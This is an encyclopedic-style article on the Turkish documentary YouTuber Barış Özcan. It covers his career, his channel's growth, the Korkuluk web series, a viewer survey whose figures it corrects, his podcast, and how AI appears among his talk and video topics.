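# Barış Özcan: career, YouTube channel and treatment of artificial intelligence

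## Education and career before YouTube

Barış Özcan is a Turkish storyteller and documentary maker. Every week he publishes a documentary about culture, science or technology on his YouTube channel, which has millions of subscribers. He also hosts a podcast, *Barış Özcan ile 111 Hz*, and narrates audiobooks about science and ideas, beginning with Carl Sagan's *Cosmos*.

*Sosyal medyanın bireylerin kişisel gelişimine etkileri* (2022), a survey of viewers by Çalapkulu and Şahin, two communication researchers at Sakarya University, places Özcan's channel among the most watched in Turkey by people who use YouTube to inform themselves. *Youtube Video Anlatılarındaki Retorik Bileşenlerin Alımlanması*, by Doru and Özmen, examines how audiences receive the rhetoric of his videos and grew out of Doru's doctoral thesis at Istanbul University. Özcan also speaks at events, and artificial intelligence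 is the first topic listed in *Barış Özcan*, his profile at İndeks Speakers Bureau, the agency that books his engagements. He came to the topic from law, design, software sales and television, and the profile lists no training in computer science.

### From law to television

According to İndeks Speakers Bureau, Özcan earned a law degree at Marmara University in Istanbul and then started out as a designer. He later became sales director for the Mediterranean countries at the software company Adobe. He also founded a creative agency called Abak.us and directed documentaries for the Turkish state broadcaster TRT, Al Jazeera and CNN Türk.

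The profile covers his career before YouTube in one sentence, without years. It omits when he graduated, who employed him as a designer, how long he stayed at Adobe, what Abak.us did for its clients and the titles of the documentaries. The earliest date in the profile is 2016, when he was already a YouTuber.

Çalapkulu and Şahin write that Özcan has posted videos regularly since 2014, which roughly marks the end of his career before YouTube. His law degree and first design work almost certainly came before that, and his Adobe post probably did too. Abak.us and the documentaries are harder to date, because İndeks may not list the steps of his career in chronological order, and he could have directed for television while running his YouTube channel.

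Özcan's reported title at Adobe, sales director for the Mediterranean countries, is plausible but unconfirmed. According to the Dubai news site Emirates 24/7, Adobe had a managing director for Southern Europe, the Mediterranean, the Middle East and Africa, whose duties included sales strategy for creative professionals. Özcan's role would fit under that position. Turkey may have belonged to a different region, at least for a time, because another Emirates 24/7 article credits Adobe's Istanbul office to Christopher Brennan, who joined in January 2006 as director for Eastern Europe. Neither article mentions Özcan or helps to date his job.

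Çalapkulu and Şahin give a different account of his business career, in which he consulted for large companies such as Apple, Adobe and LinkedIn, held jobs related to social media, directed documentaries and spoke at more than 600 conferences. They mention neither the law degree nor Abak.us, and they do not call him a sales director. A sales director normally works inside the company and is responsible for its revenue in a territory, while a consultant may advise it for a few days a year. Özcan may have done both at different times, or one description may be a loose version of the other. The directorship is the more specific claim and would be easier for a former colleague to contradict, which counts slightly in its favour. It is also odd that İndeks omits Apple and LinkedIn, since a speakers' agency has good reason to mention such companies. Perhaps the engagements were small, or perhaps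 the agency wanted a short paragraph.

Özcan himself has described these years differently. In the spring of 2018, the journalist Efe Daşman interviewed him for the magazine *Marketing Türkiye* and asked him to compare his life before and after YouTube. Özcan said he had already been trying to tell stories about art, design and technology in various settings, but had reached only a small audience. He did not mention law, Adobe or his agency. By this account, he never really changed profession from design to storytelling, because he had been telling stories all along and YouTube brought him a larger audience. The documentaries would fit this account, though he did not say which settings he meant, and successful people tend to make their past sound more direct than it was. Neither the interview nor the agency's profile explains why a law graduate took up design.

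### How far to trust the biography

İndeks wrote its profile to win bookings and chose the details accordingly. In a shorter description of Özcan lower on the same page, the agency keeps Adobe, Abak.us and the three broadcasters but drops the law degree and the design work, presumably because corporate clients care less about them. This selection doesn't make any item false, but it makes the profile a poor guide to which jobs were long or important.

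Çalapkulu and Şahin's academic journal article set out to measure what viewers get from the channel, and for Özcan's career it cites his own website as of 2021. İndeks gives no sources and very likely got its facts from him as well. The two accounts agree that he had some connection with Adobe and directed documentaries, but both may be repeating his own description of himself.

The outline of Özcan's career before YouTube is probably right. He has described it to an audience of millions, and Marmara University, Adobe and three broadcasters could each contradict a false claim. His job titles, the importance of each post and the order of the later steps are less certain.

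Outside sources confirm one item in the profile, though it concerns his YouTube years rather than Marmara, Adobe or Abak.us. İndeks states that YouTube made him an ambassador in 2016 for Creators for Change, a programme that supported video makers working against hate speech, racism and xenophobia. YouTube's own announcement, which Tubefilter (2016), a news site on online video, dates to September of that year, lists him among the first six ambassadors. Çalapkulu and Şahin, again citing his website, call him one of 12 ambassadors, but YouTube's *New Creators for Change ambassadors and resources are here!* added five in December 2016, bringing the total to 11. A later appointment could account for the twelfth.

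Özcan shares his name with an assistant professor who teaches computer engineering at Bahçeşehir University. The artificial intelligence courses in the university's *Dr. Öğr. Üyesi Barış Özcan* and the computer-vision papers in its *Assist. Prof. Barış Özcan* belong to the professor. Screen credits would be the natural way to recover the missing documentary titles, but film databases may also list other people with the same name. ScreenSearch's *Barış Özcan*, an entry in a British streaming guide, has a single writing credit and nothing that connects it with the YouTuber.

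## The YouTube channel: growth, format and audience

### Growth

According to his website, Özcan began posting videos regularly in 2014. The journalist Daşman interviewed him in the spring of 2018, after the 3 April attack on YouTube's headquarters, which Daşman asked about. Daşman treated the previous three years as Özcan's time on YouTube. The dates may differ slightly because outsiders can take months to notice a new channel. By the time of the interview, the channel had 1.46 million subscribers and nearly 90 million views, or roughly 60 views per subscriber.

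The next figure, from 2021, is harder to use because the platforms it covers are not named. In *Sosyal medyanın bireylerin kişisel gelişimine etkileri*, Çalapkulu and Şahin write that Özcan reached more than 6 million followers, citing his website. Later counts of YouTube subscribers alone help a little. The marketing-analytics site HypeAuditor, which ranks Turkish channels monthly, gives him 6.6 million subscribers in March 2025 (*Top Science & Technology YouTube Channels in Turkey*) and 6.7 million in May (*The Top Channels in the Science & Technology Category in Turkey*).

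The channel gained a little over 5 million subscribers in the seven years from April 2018 to May 2025. The 2021 figure of 6 million "followers" shouldn't be compared directly with the subscriber counts for those two dates, because it may be a total across platforms. "Followers" is the usual word on Instagram and Twitter, and a creator has good reason to give a combined total on his own website. If all 6 million were YouTube subscribers, the channel gained about 4.5 million in some three years and then fewer than 700,000 in the next four. This is possible, because growth slows once a channel has reached most of the people likely to want it.

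HypeAuditor ranked the channel first in its category by subscribers in both months. The site also calls it the most viewed, but its own table contradicts this. In May 2025 Özcan's videos averaged about 399,000 views, while those of Evrim Ağacı, a channel with 4.4 million subscribers, averaged about 710,000. (HypeAuditor labels these numbers as averages in the table but describes them elsewhere on the page as the month's views.) Özcan's average views equaled about 6% of his subscriber count, compared with 16% for Evrim Ağacı and 1% for Herşey Dahil, the second-largest channel on the list. Some of his 6.7 million subscribers presumably joined years ago and no longer watch, so the subscriber count is a better measure of how many people the channel has attracted over its lifetime than of its audience in a given week.

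### The audience and the sponsors, in his own words

In 2018 the journalist Daşman, who thought comedy and make-up dominated Turkish YouTube, asked Özcan whether he had expected a channel like his to attract so much interest. Özcan said he had not, and that it still surprised him. He thought viewers had changed over the previous three years and now came from many age groups and had many interests, so Turkish videos on other subjects would find an audience. He considered nearly every category saturated in English but saw a lot left to explore in Turkish.

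He gave no numbers, and his channel's recent success may have made him quick to believe in unmet demand. But Erkcan Özcan, a particle physicist who shares his surname, later made a similar observation in *Q&A*, an interview for the magazine *Physics Today* (Doğan, 2022). The physicist saw a vacuum in Turkish-language popular science and had been helping to fill it since mid-2020 with monthly videos on the YouTube platform FluTV, which averaged more than 600,000 views. By May 2025, HypeAuditor listed 20 Turkish science and technology channels with at least a million subscribers. The category is loose and includes exam preparation and cryptocurrency, but the field was clearly less empty than in 2018.

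Özcan mostly watched channels in English. He told Daşman that people could find good channels if they were patient enough to ignore the trending list and look beyond YouTube's recommendations. A few months earlier, he had shared a list of 25 Turkish channels that he thought were good despite their small followings, and he said many of his viewers were delighted to discover them.

Daşman had noticed less paid promotion and product placement in Özcan's videos than in other YouTubers' and asked him why. Özcan answered that his relationship with viewers rested on trust and that keeping this trust was his first priority. As the channel grew, many brands approached him, and he turned most down because they did not suit the channel or offered his viewers nothing of value. He tried to recommend products and services he used. When he could not use a product himself, he considered whether it would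 benefit his audience.

He also insisted that the brand must not determine the content. He compared a sponsor to a dinner guest. Özcan decides what to serve and how to cook it, and adds the brand's communication strategy as a sauce, which still leaves the sponsor some influence. He added that video makers need to understand a brand's strategy better, and that a sponsored video works when the brand's story overlaps with his own and his viewers'.

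Özcan also said brands should look for people whose advice a particular audience trusts, instead of trying to reach as many people as possible, a habit he thought they had carried over from traditional advertising. He admitted that real influence is very hard to measure.

*Marketing Türkiye* is a trade magazine, so some of its readers were in a position to hire Özcan. A YouTuber who says he refuses most offers also makes himself look more valuable to sponsors, and Özcan's description of a trusted adviser fits him fairly well. He didn't say how many offers he had refused or name any of the brands. Daşman's remark about the small amount of advertising gives his claim some support because it came from the interviewer, but it was also an impression rather than a count.

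### The format

İndeks Speakers Bureau calls Özcan's weekly videos "personal documentaries". According to Çalapkulu and Şahin, he mostly informs viewers and tells stories about science, art, design and literature, and he often posts videos that encourage viewers to improve themselves. The statistics site Social Blade filed the channel under education, while HypeAuditor puts it under science and technology.

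In *DİJİTAL HİKÂYE ANLATICILIĞINDA GÖRSELLEŞTİRME SÜRECİ*, the communication scholar Ökmen uses Özcan, who describes himself as a digital storyteller, as a case study of how storytelling has changed. Traditional storytellers went from village to village and performed from memory in coffee houses or private homes. They needed no equipment, and their small audiences could respond immediately. A storyteller on YouTube relies mainly on visuals and needs technical skill and equipment. The audience can be any size, but it can respond only after the video is published.

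Ökmen stresses the importance of a consistent look on YouTube, where a viewer may arrive from any other video. Özcan and some other Turkish YouTubers planned theirs in advance, including the logo, clothes, set, recurring objects and manner of speaking. Ökmen compares this to a television programme that always opens with the same music and set, so that viewers recognise it before anyone speaks. The study, which relies on documents and observation, describes the design well but cannot establish whether these features help viewers recognise the channel or make them watch for longer.

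### Creators for Change and *Korkuluk*

After YouTube named Özcan an ambassador for Creators for Change in 2016, it invited him to make something for the programme and supported the production. He and his team wrote and shot the resulting web series, *Korkuluk* (*Scarecrow*), in New York in Turkish and English. IMDb's *Baris Ozcan* credits him as the series' writer and as an actor playing a character with his own name. The entry also lists a soldier's part in a 2024 historical series, but that credit may well belong to another Barış Özcan.

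Özcan told Daşman that he believed the kinds of extremism the programme opposed all grew out of fear of the unknown, and that he had recently made a song about it. The series turns this belief into a detective story. TheTVDB's *Korkuluk* (2017), an entry in a user-edited database, classes it as a six-part mystery thriller. According to a plot summary on another TheTVDB page, a New York homicide detective, James D'Angelo, finds a connection between seemingly ordinary, unrelated murders. The motives involve race, sexual orientation, xenophobia and extremism, and all the killings took place at supposedly haunted sites. The summary explains the title by comparing people to crows, which stay away from a scarecrow only because they think it is dangerous. People's phobias and hatreds are the scarecrows, and D'Angelo has to ask who put them there.

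Özcan's explanation of hatred leaves out a good deal. People also hate neighbours they have known all their lives, and some hatred has more to do with land, jobs or contempt than with fear. He presented the view to Daşman as a belief and cited no research. It still makes a workable plot because the murderers can be different people who share only the fear that drove them.

The second episode came out on 19 September 2017 and runs for 11 minutes. Its page on Özcan's website, *Creators for Change* (2017), has a machine-made transcript that garbles some of the speech, but his introduction is clear. Before the story resumes, he warns viewers that he will keep interrupting. He explains that YouTube is an interactive medium and that he wants to make full use of it, so he would rather explore the story with viewers than tell them to sit back and watch a film he had made. He asks them to imagine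 sitting with him in a screening room and analysing the film together, which makes their comments important.

Özcan then describes the characters, starting with one named Barış Özcan, though he won't say whether he is exactly playing himself. This Barış is writing a crime novel about the prejudices that survive even in modern societies. He has asked the New York police for help and, after much bureaucracy, is allowed to ride along with a detective, although he is a civilian and a foreigner. The detective, D'Angelo, is an eccentric in tattered clothes who is days away from retirement. His superior, Greg Sapolsky, is an old friend who gives him simple, safe jobs to keep him occupied, and so far is only a voice on the telephone. Özcan adds that Sapolsky had another reason for pairing the two men, which viewers will learn only at the end.

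In the next scene, D'Angelo complains to Sapolsky by phone that he is a detective, not a babysitter, and promises not to tell the visitor the story about the serial killer. Özcan then returns, goes over what has happened and picks out a card as a clue. He asks what the card means and who put it there.

The fourth episode came out two days later and lasts nine minutes. Its transcript on Özcan's page is in worse condition, but the outline is readable. D'Angelo describes two old murders that he could never stop thinking about. A phrase at the first crime scene seemed to point to the street in Lower Manhattan where the second murder took place. His colleagues considered this a coincidence because the police had caught both killers and had their written confessions. D'Angelo accepts that there was no serial killer but still thinks the deaths mean something. The two men then end up behind a jammed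 door and find a rope. Özcan, as narrator, remarks that this time they have actually found an *ipucu*, the Turkish word for "clue", which literally means "the end of a rope". His closing commentary refers to Agatha Christie and Plato.

The dates fit a schedule of one episode a day, which matches what he told Daşman, that the series was six days of brainstorming. He opened and closed each episode with a few facts and some questions, and viewers replied with comments and theories. The mystery thus also led viewers into a conversation about prejudice.

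A scripted thriller is unusual for a channel that publishes weekly documentaries. In his own part, Özcan speaks directly to the viewer, explains what he is doing, and moves from a small object to a large idea, which is probably closer to his normal work. Daşman told him *Korkuluk* had attracted great interest, but gave no viewing figures. Özcan said he wanted to make more projects about change, both with YouTube and with other people and institutions.

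### What viewers say they get from it

Çalapkulu and Şahin studied whether the channel affects people's motivation to develop themselves. They used the theory of reasoned action, which the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen published in 1975. In this theory, people's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it and on what they think others expect of them, and the intention predicts whether they will do it. Çalapkulu and Şahin asked only about attitudes and intentions, leaving out the expectations of others.

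Their online form had eight questions, four of them on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They sent the link by email and posted it on Twitter, blogs and forums. The 110 people who answered included 58 men and 52 women, and almost half were between 21 and 30. Of the 110, 64 said that they watched or followed the channel and 46 said that they did not. Everyone rated the same three statements about it, with these average scores out of 5:

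| Statement | Followers (64) | Others (46) | Aged 10–20 (21) | Aged 21–30 (53) | Aged 31–65 (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It helps me discover new interests and information | 4.45 | 2.76 | 4.24 | 4.00 | 3.08 |
| It motivates me towards personal development | 4.28 | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.83 | 3.47 |
| It contributes to my personal development | 4.22 | 2.65 | 3.86 | 3.77 | 3.08 |

Of the three statements, followers agreed most strongly that the channel helped them discover new interests. This statement is also the most modest and the easiest for a viewer to judge.

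Respondents over 30 gave lower ratings, but each age group's ratings include people who do not follow the channel, and a smaller share of the older respondents followed it. In the article's figures, Çalapkulu and Şahin numbered the age groups 1, 2 and 3 from youngest to oldest, and the followers' average was 1.95, so the youngest group must have had three more followers than the oldest. The youngest group had 21 members, so at most 18 of the 36 people over 30 followed the channel, compared with at least 46 of the 74 aged 30 or under. Some of the age gap in ratings therefore probably reflects who watches Özcan, and the survey does not show how much older followers value his videos.

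Çalapkulu and Şahin also asked all 110 respondents to rate the statement "I value personal development". They report averages of 4.50 for the 64 followers, 3.65 for the other 46 and 4.26 for the whole group, but the 3.65 must be wrong. The article gives it as 3.6547, and no set of 46 whole-number answers has that average. The article also lists how many people chose each answer, and these scores add up to 469, which confirms the overall average of 4.26. The followers account for 288 of those points, which leaves 181 for the other 46 people, an average of about 3.93. The gap between followers and others is therefore about 0.57 points, not the 0.85 implied by the reported averages.

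Another of their results overstates the connection. They write that 77% of the people who value personal development follow the channel. Ninety respondents said they value it, and 77% of 90 is 69, but the whole survey included only 64 followers, so the true share cannot be higher than 71%.

Even with the right numbers, the survey cannot show that the channel changed anyone. Çalapkulu and Şahin describe their sample as random, but they shared a link and people chose whether to answer. More than half of the respondents followed the channel, so the link probably spread well among people who already liked Özcan. The survey also questioned people only once. People who care about personal development may seek out his videos, or the videos may make them care more, and either would produce the same gap. A survey that questioned new viewers when they started watching and again a year later, alongside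 similar people who never watched, could help separate these explanations.

Çalapkulu and Şahin are inconsistent about the channel's effect on its followers' attitudes. They conclude that the effect was positive, but they also call their study very limited and acknowledge that they have no data showing that the channel created the attitudes they measured. They see their findings as agreeing with Sokolova and Perez's research on fitness influencers, in which YouTube channels encouraged people who were already interested but did not get others to act. This would mean that Özcan's videos mostly strengthen his viewers' existing curiosity.

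## Podcast, talks and artificial intelligence as a topic

### The podcast and the audiobooks

In 2021 Özcan added a regular podcast, Podbee Media's *Barış Özcan ile 111 Hz*, to his weekly videos. According to its entry in an online directory, the podcast tells stories from art, design and technology, the same three fields Özcan had named to Daşman in 2018.

Episode 184 came out on 19 May 2025. It and the four before it appeared on consecutive Mondays:

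| Episode | Date (2025) | Title in English | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 21 April | Anger: Friend or Enemy? | 22 |
| 181 | 28 April | Adolescence: Can Vulnerability Turn into Cruelty? | 28 |
| 182 | 5 May | The Effect of the Seasons: Why Does Spring Feel Good? | 22 |
| 183 | 12 May | The Courage to Realise Your Idea: Entrepreneurship | 27 |
| 184 | 19 May | A Guide to Finding Accurate Information in the Post-Truth Age | 20 |

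If Özcan released an episode every week, the series would have begun in mid-November 2021. If it began in January of that year, he released about four episodes every five weeks. The whole series runs to roughly 73 hours if these five episodes are of typical length.

None of the five titles is obviously about art or design, and three concern feelings and behaviour. Özcan told Daşman in 2018 that he had learned a lot in the previous three years and felt he was coming to understand human psychology better. He also said he now saw what he read and watched differently, like the person with a hammer who sees nails everywhere. The episode on *Adolescence* may be an example of this. Its title keeps the English word, so it probably refers to the British television drama of that name, released in March 2025, about a 13-year-old boy accused of murder.

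In his audiobooks, Özcan reads other people's writing rather than his own. İndeks Speakers Bureau names only the first, *Cosmos*, which the American astronomer Carl Sagan wrote to accompany his 1980 television series, *Cosmos: A Personal Voyage*. The choice suits Özcan, whose agency calls his videos personal documentaries, though a narrator does not necessarily share an author's opinions.

### Talks

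*Sosyal medyanın bireylerin kişisel gelişimine etkileri* reports that Özcan has given 600-odd conference talks, a total that probably includes many from before 2014, when he began posting videos regularly. Giving them all between 2014 and 2021 would have meant about 86 a year, which would be hard to combine with a weekly video, and the pandemic closed most venues from the spring of 2020. Çalapkulu and Şahin also mention the talks alongside his corporate and documentary work, before they discuss YouTube, which suggests that many were earlier. The count may also include company events and online appearances, since "conference" can be used broadly.

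İndeks gives no total but says he has spoken on many stages, including TEDx, a series of local events run by independent organisers under licence from the American conference organisation TED. Neither the agency nor the two researchers give the title, city or date of any talk, so nobody can check the figure of 600 against a list of events.

The agency is more specific about what a client can book. It offers three topics, all in Turkish:

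- "People and Organisations in the Age of AI" covers how generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, is changing the way people work, learn and make decisions. Özcan tells this through concrete stories.
- "Reading the Future: Technology, Science and Big Trends" deals with the scientific and technological shifts of the next decade and what they mean for business.
- "Communication That Starts With a Question" draws on his experience as a documentary maker to explain how to turn complex ideas into stories that people remember.

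Özcan can give any of these talks as a keynote, on a panel or in a moderated conversation. İndeks passes the client's goals and audience profile to him and then agrees the title and format with the client, so a talk about AI for a bank might differ a good deal from one for a school. The agency does not say how often he has given each talk, or when he first offered the one on AI.

### Virtual life and reliable information

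In the 2018 interview, Özcan gave some of his views on technology, although AI did not come up. Daşman asked about the attack on YouTube's headquarters that April, and whether becoming an internet celebrity had become a matter of life and death. Özcan first mentioned factors specific to the attack: easier access to guns, YouTube's new policies for video makers and the attacker's mental instability. But he agreed that for some people it did seem to have become a fight to the death.

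He said that for some people social media had become life itself, and that "we" had made bubbles for ourselves and begun to live in them. He often talked about virtual reality in his videos, and he added that nobody needs a headset to enter it. He said people should remember that what they see online is virtual, question whether it is true, and pursue real happiness instead of the virtual kind.

This is a moral view of social media, and he offered no research for it. It fits his advice elsewhere in the interview to look past the trending list and YouTube's recommendations. His "we" includes himself, which is fair, since he depends on the platform for his audience.

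In 2025, seven years after telling people to question what they see, he returned to a related subject in episode 184 of the podcast. The title describes it as a guide to finding accurate information in a "post-truth" period, a term that usually refers to public debate in which emotion and personal belief count for more than facts. Such a guide would presumably have to explain how to question what one sees. AI-generated images and text would be an obvious example, but the title does not mention them.

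### Artificial intelligence

Only one of the videos and episodes that İndeks and Podbee Media list has AI in its title, the May 2026 video "Are You Using AI, or Is It Using You?" It is very unlikely to be his first on the subject, because by then he had been making videos regularly for about 12 years, technology was one of his main themes, and generative AI had been in the news for several years. The year he first covered AI is unknown.

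The five podcast titles reveal little about how often he covers AI. They represent less than 3% of the 184 episodes, and even if one episode in ten were about AI, a run of five without it would be more likely than not. General descriptions of his work are also too broad to help, because AI could come under technology or science.

The other video on the agency's page is "Five Big Trends That Will Change the World in 2026", from January of that year. The title doesn't name the trends, though AI may well be one of them. İndeks shows only these two of what must be hundreds of his videos, and each matches a talk it sells: the January video goes with "Reading the Future" and the May one with "People and Organisations in the Age of AI". The agency probably chose them to show clients what they could book, so they are weak evidence of how often he makes videos about AI.

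The title of the May video raises the possibility that people who think they are using AI are themselves being used. That could refer to companies collecting their data, a habit they cannot break, or skills they lose by giving AI too much of their work. The video might also conclude that most people have little to worry about. A question in a title attracts viewers whatever the answer, and Özcan, who offers a talk on communication that starts with a question, knows this. His 2018 warning about virtual life, which the title may bring to mind, was about social media, and the title alone is not enough to establish that he later extended it to AI.

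The description of the AI talk goes slightly further. It presupposes that generative AI is already changing work, learning and decisions, but does not indicate whether Özcan welcomes those changes. The wording may be the agency's own, and it suits a corporate client who wants to know what AI means for staff.

The sources consulted do not give Özcan's views on the risks of AI, alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or regulation. He did not discuss these subjects with Daşman, and İndeks attributes no opinion on them to him. He may have given one in a video, podcast episode or talk. His choice of topics does not show what he thinks, because someone who fears advanced AI and someone who thinks the fears are exaggerated could both give a talk about how it is changing the workplace.
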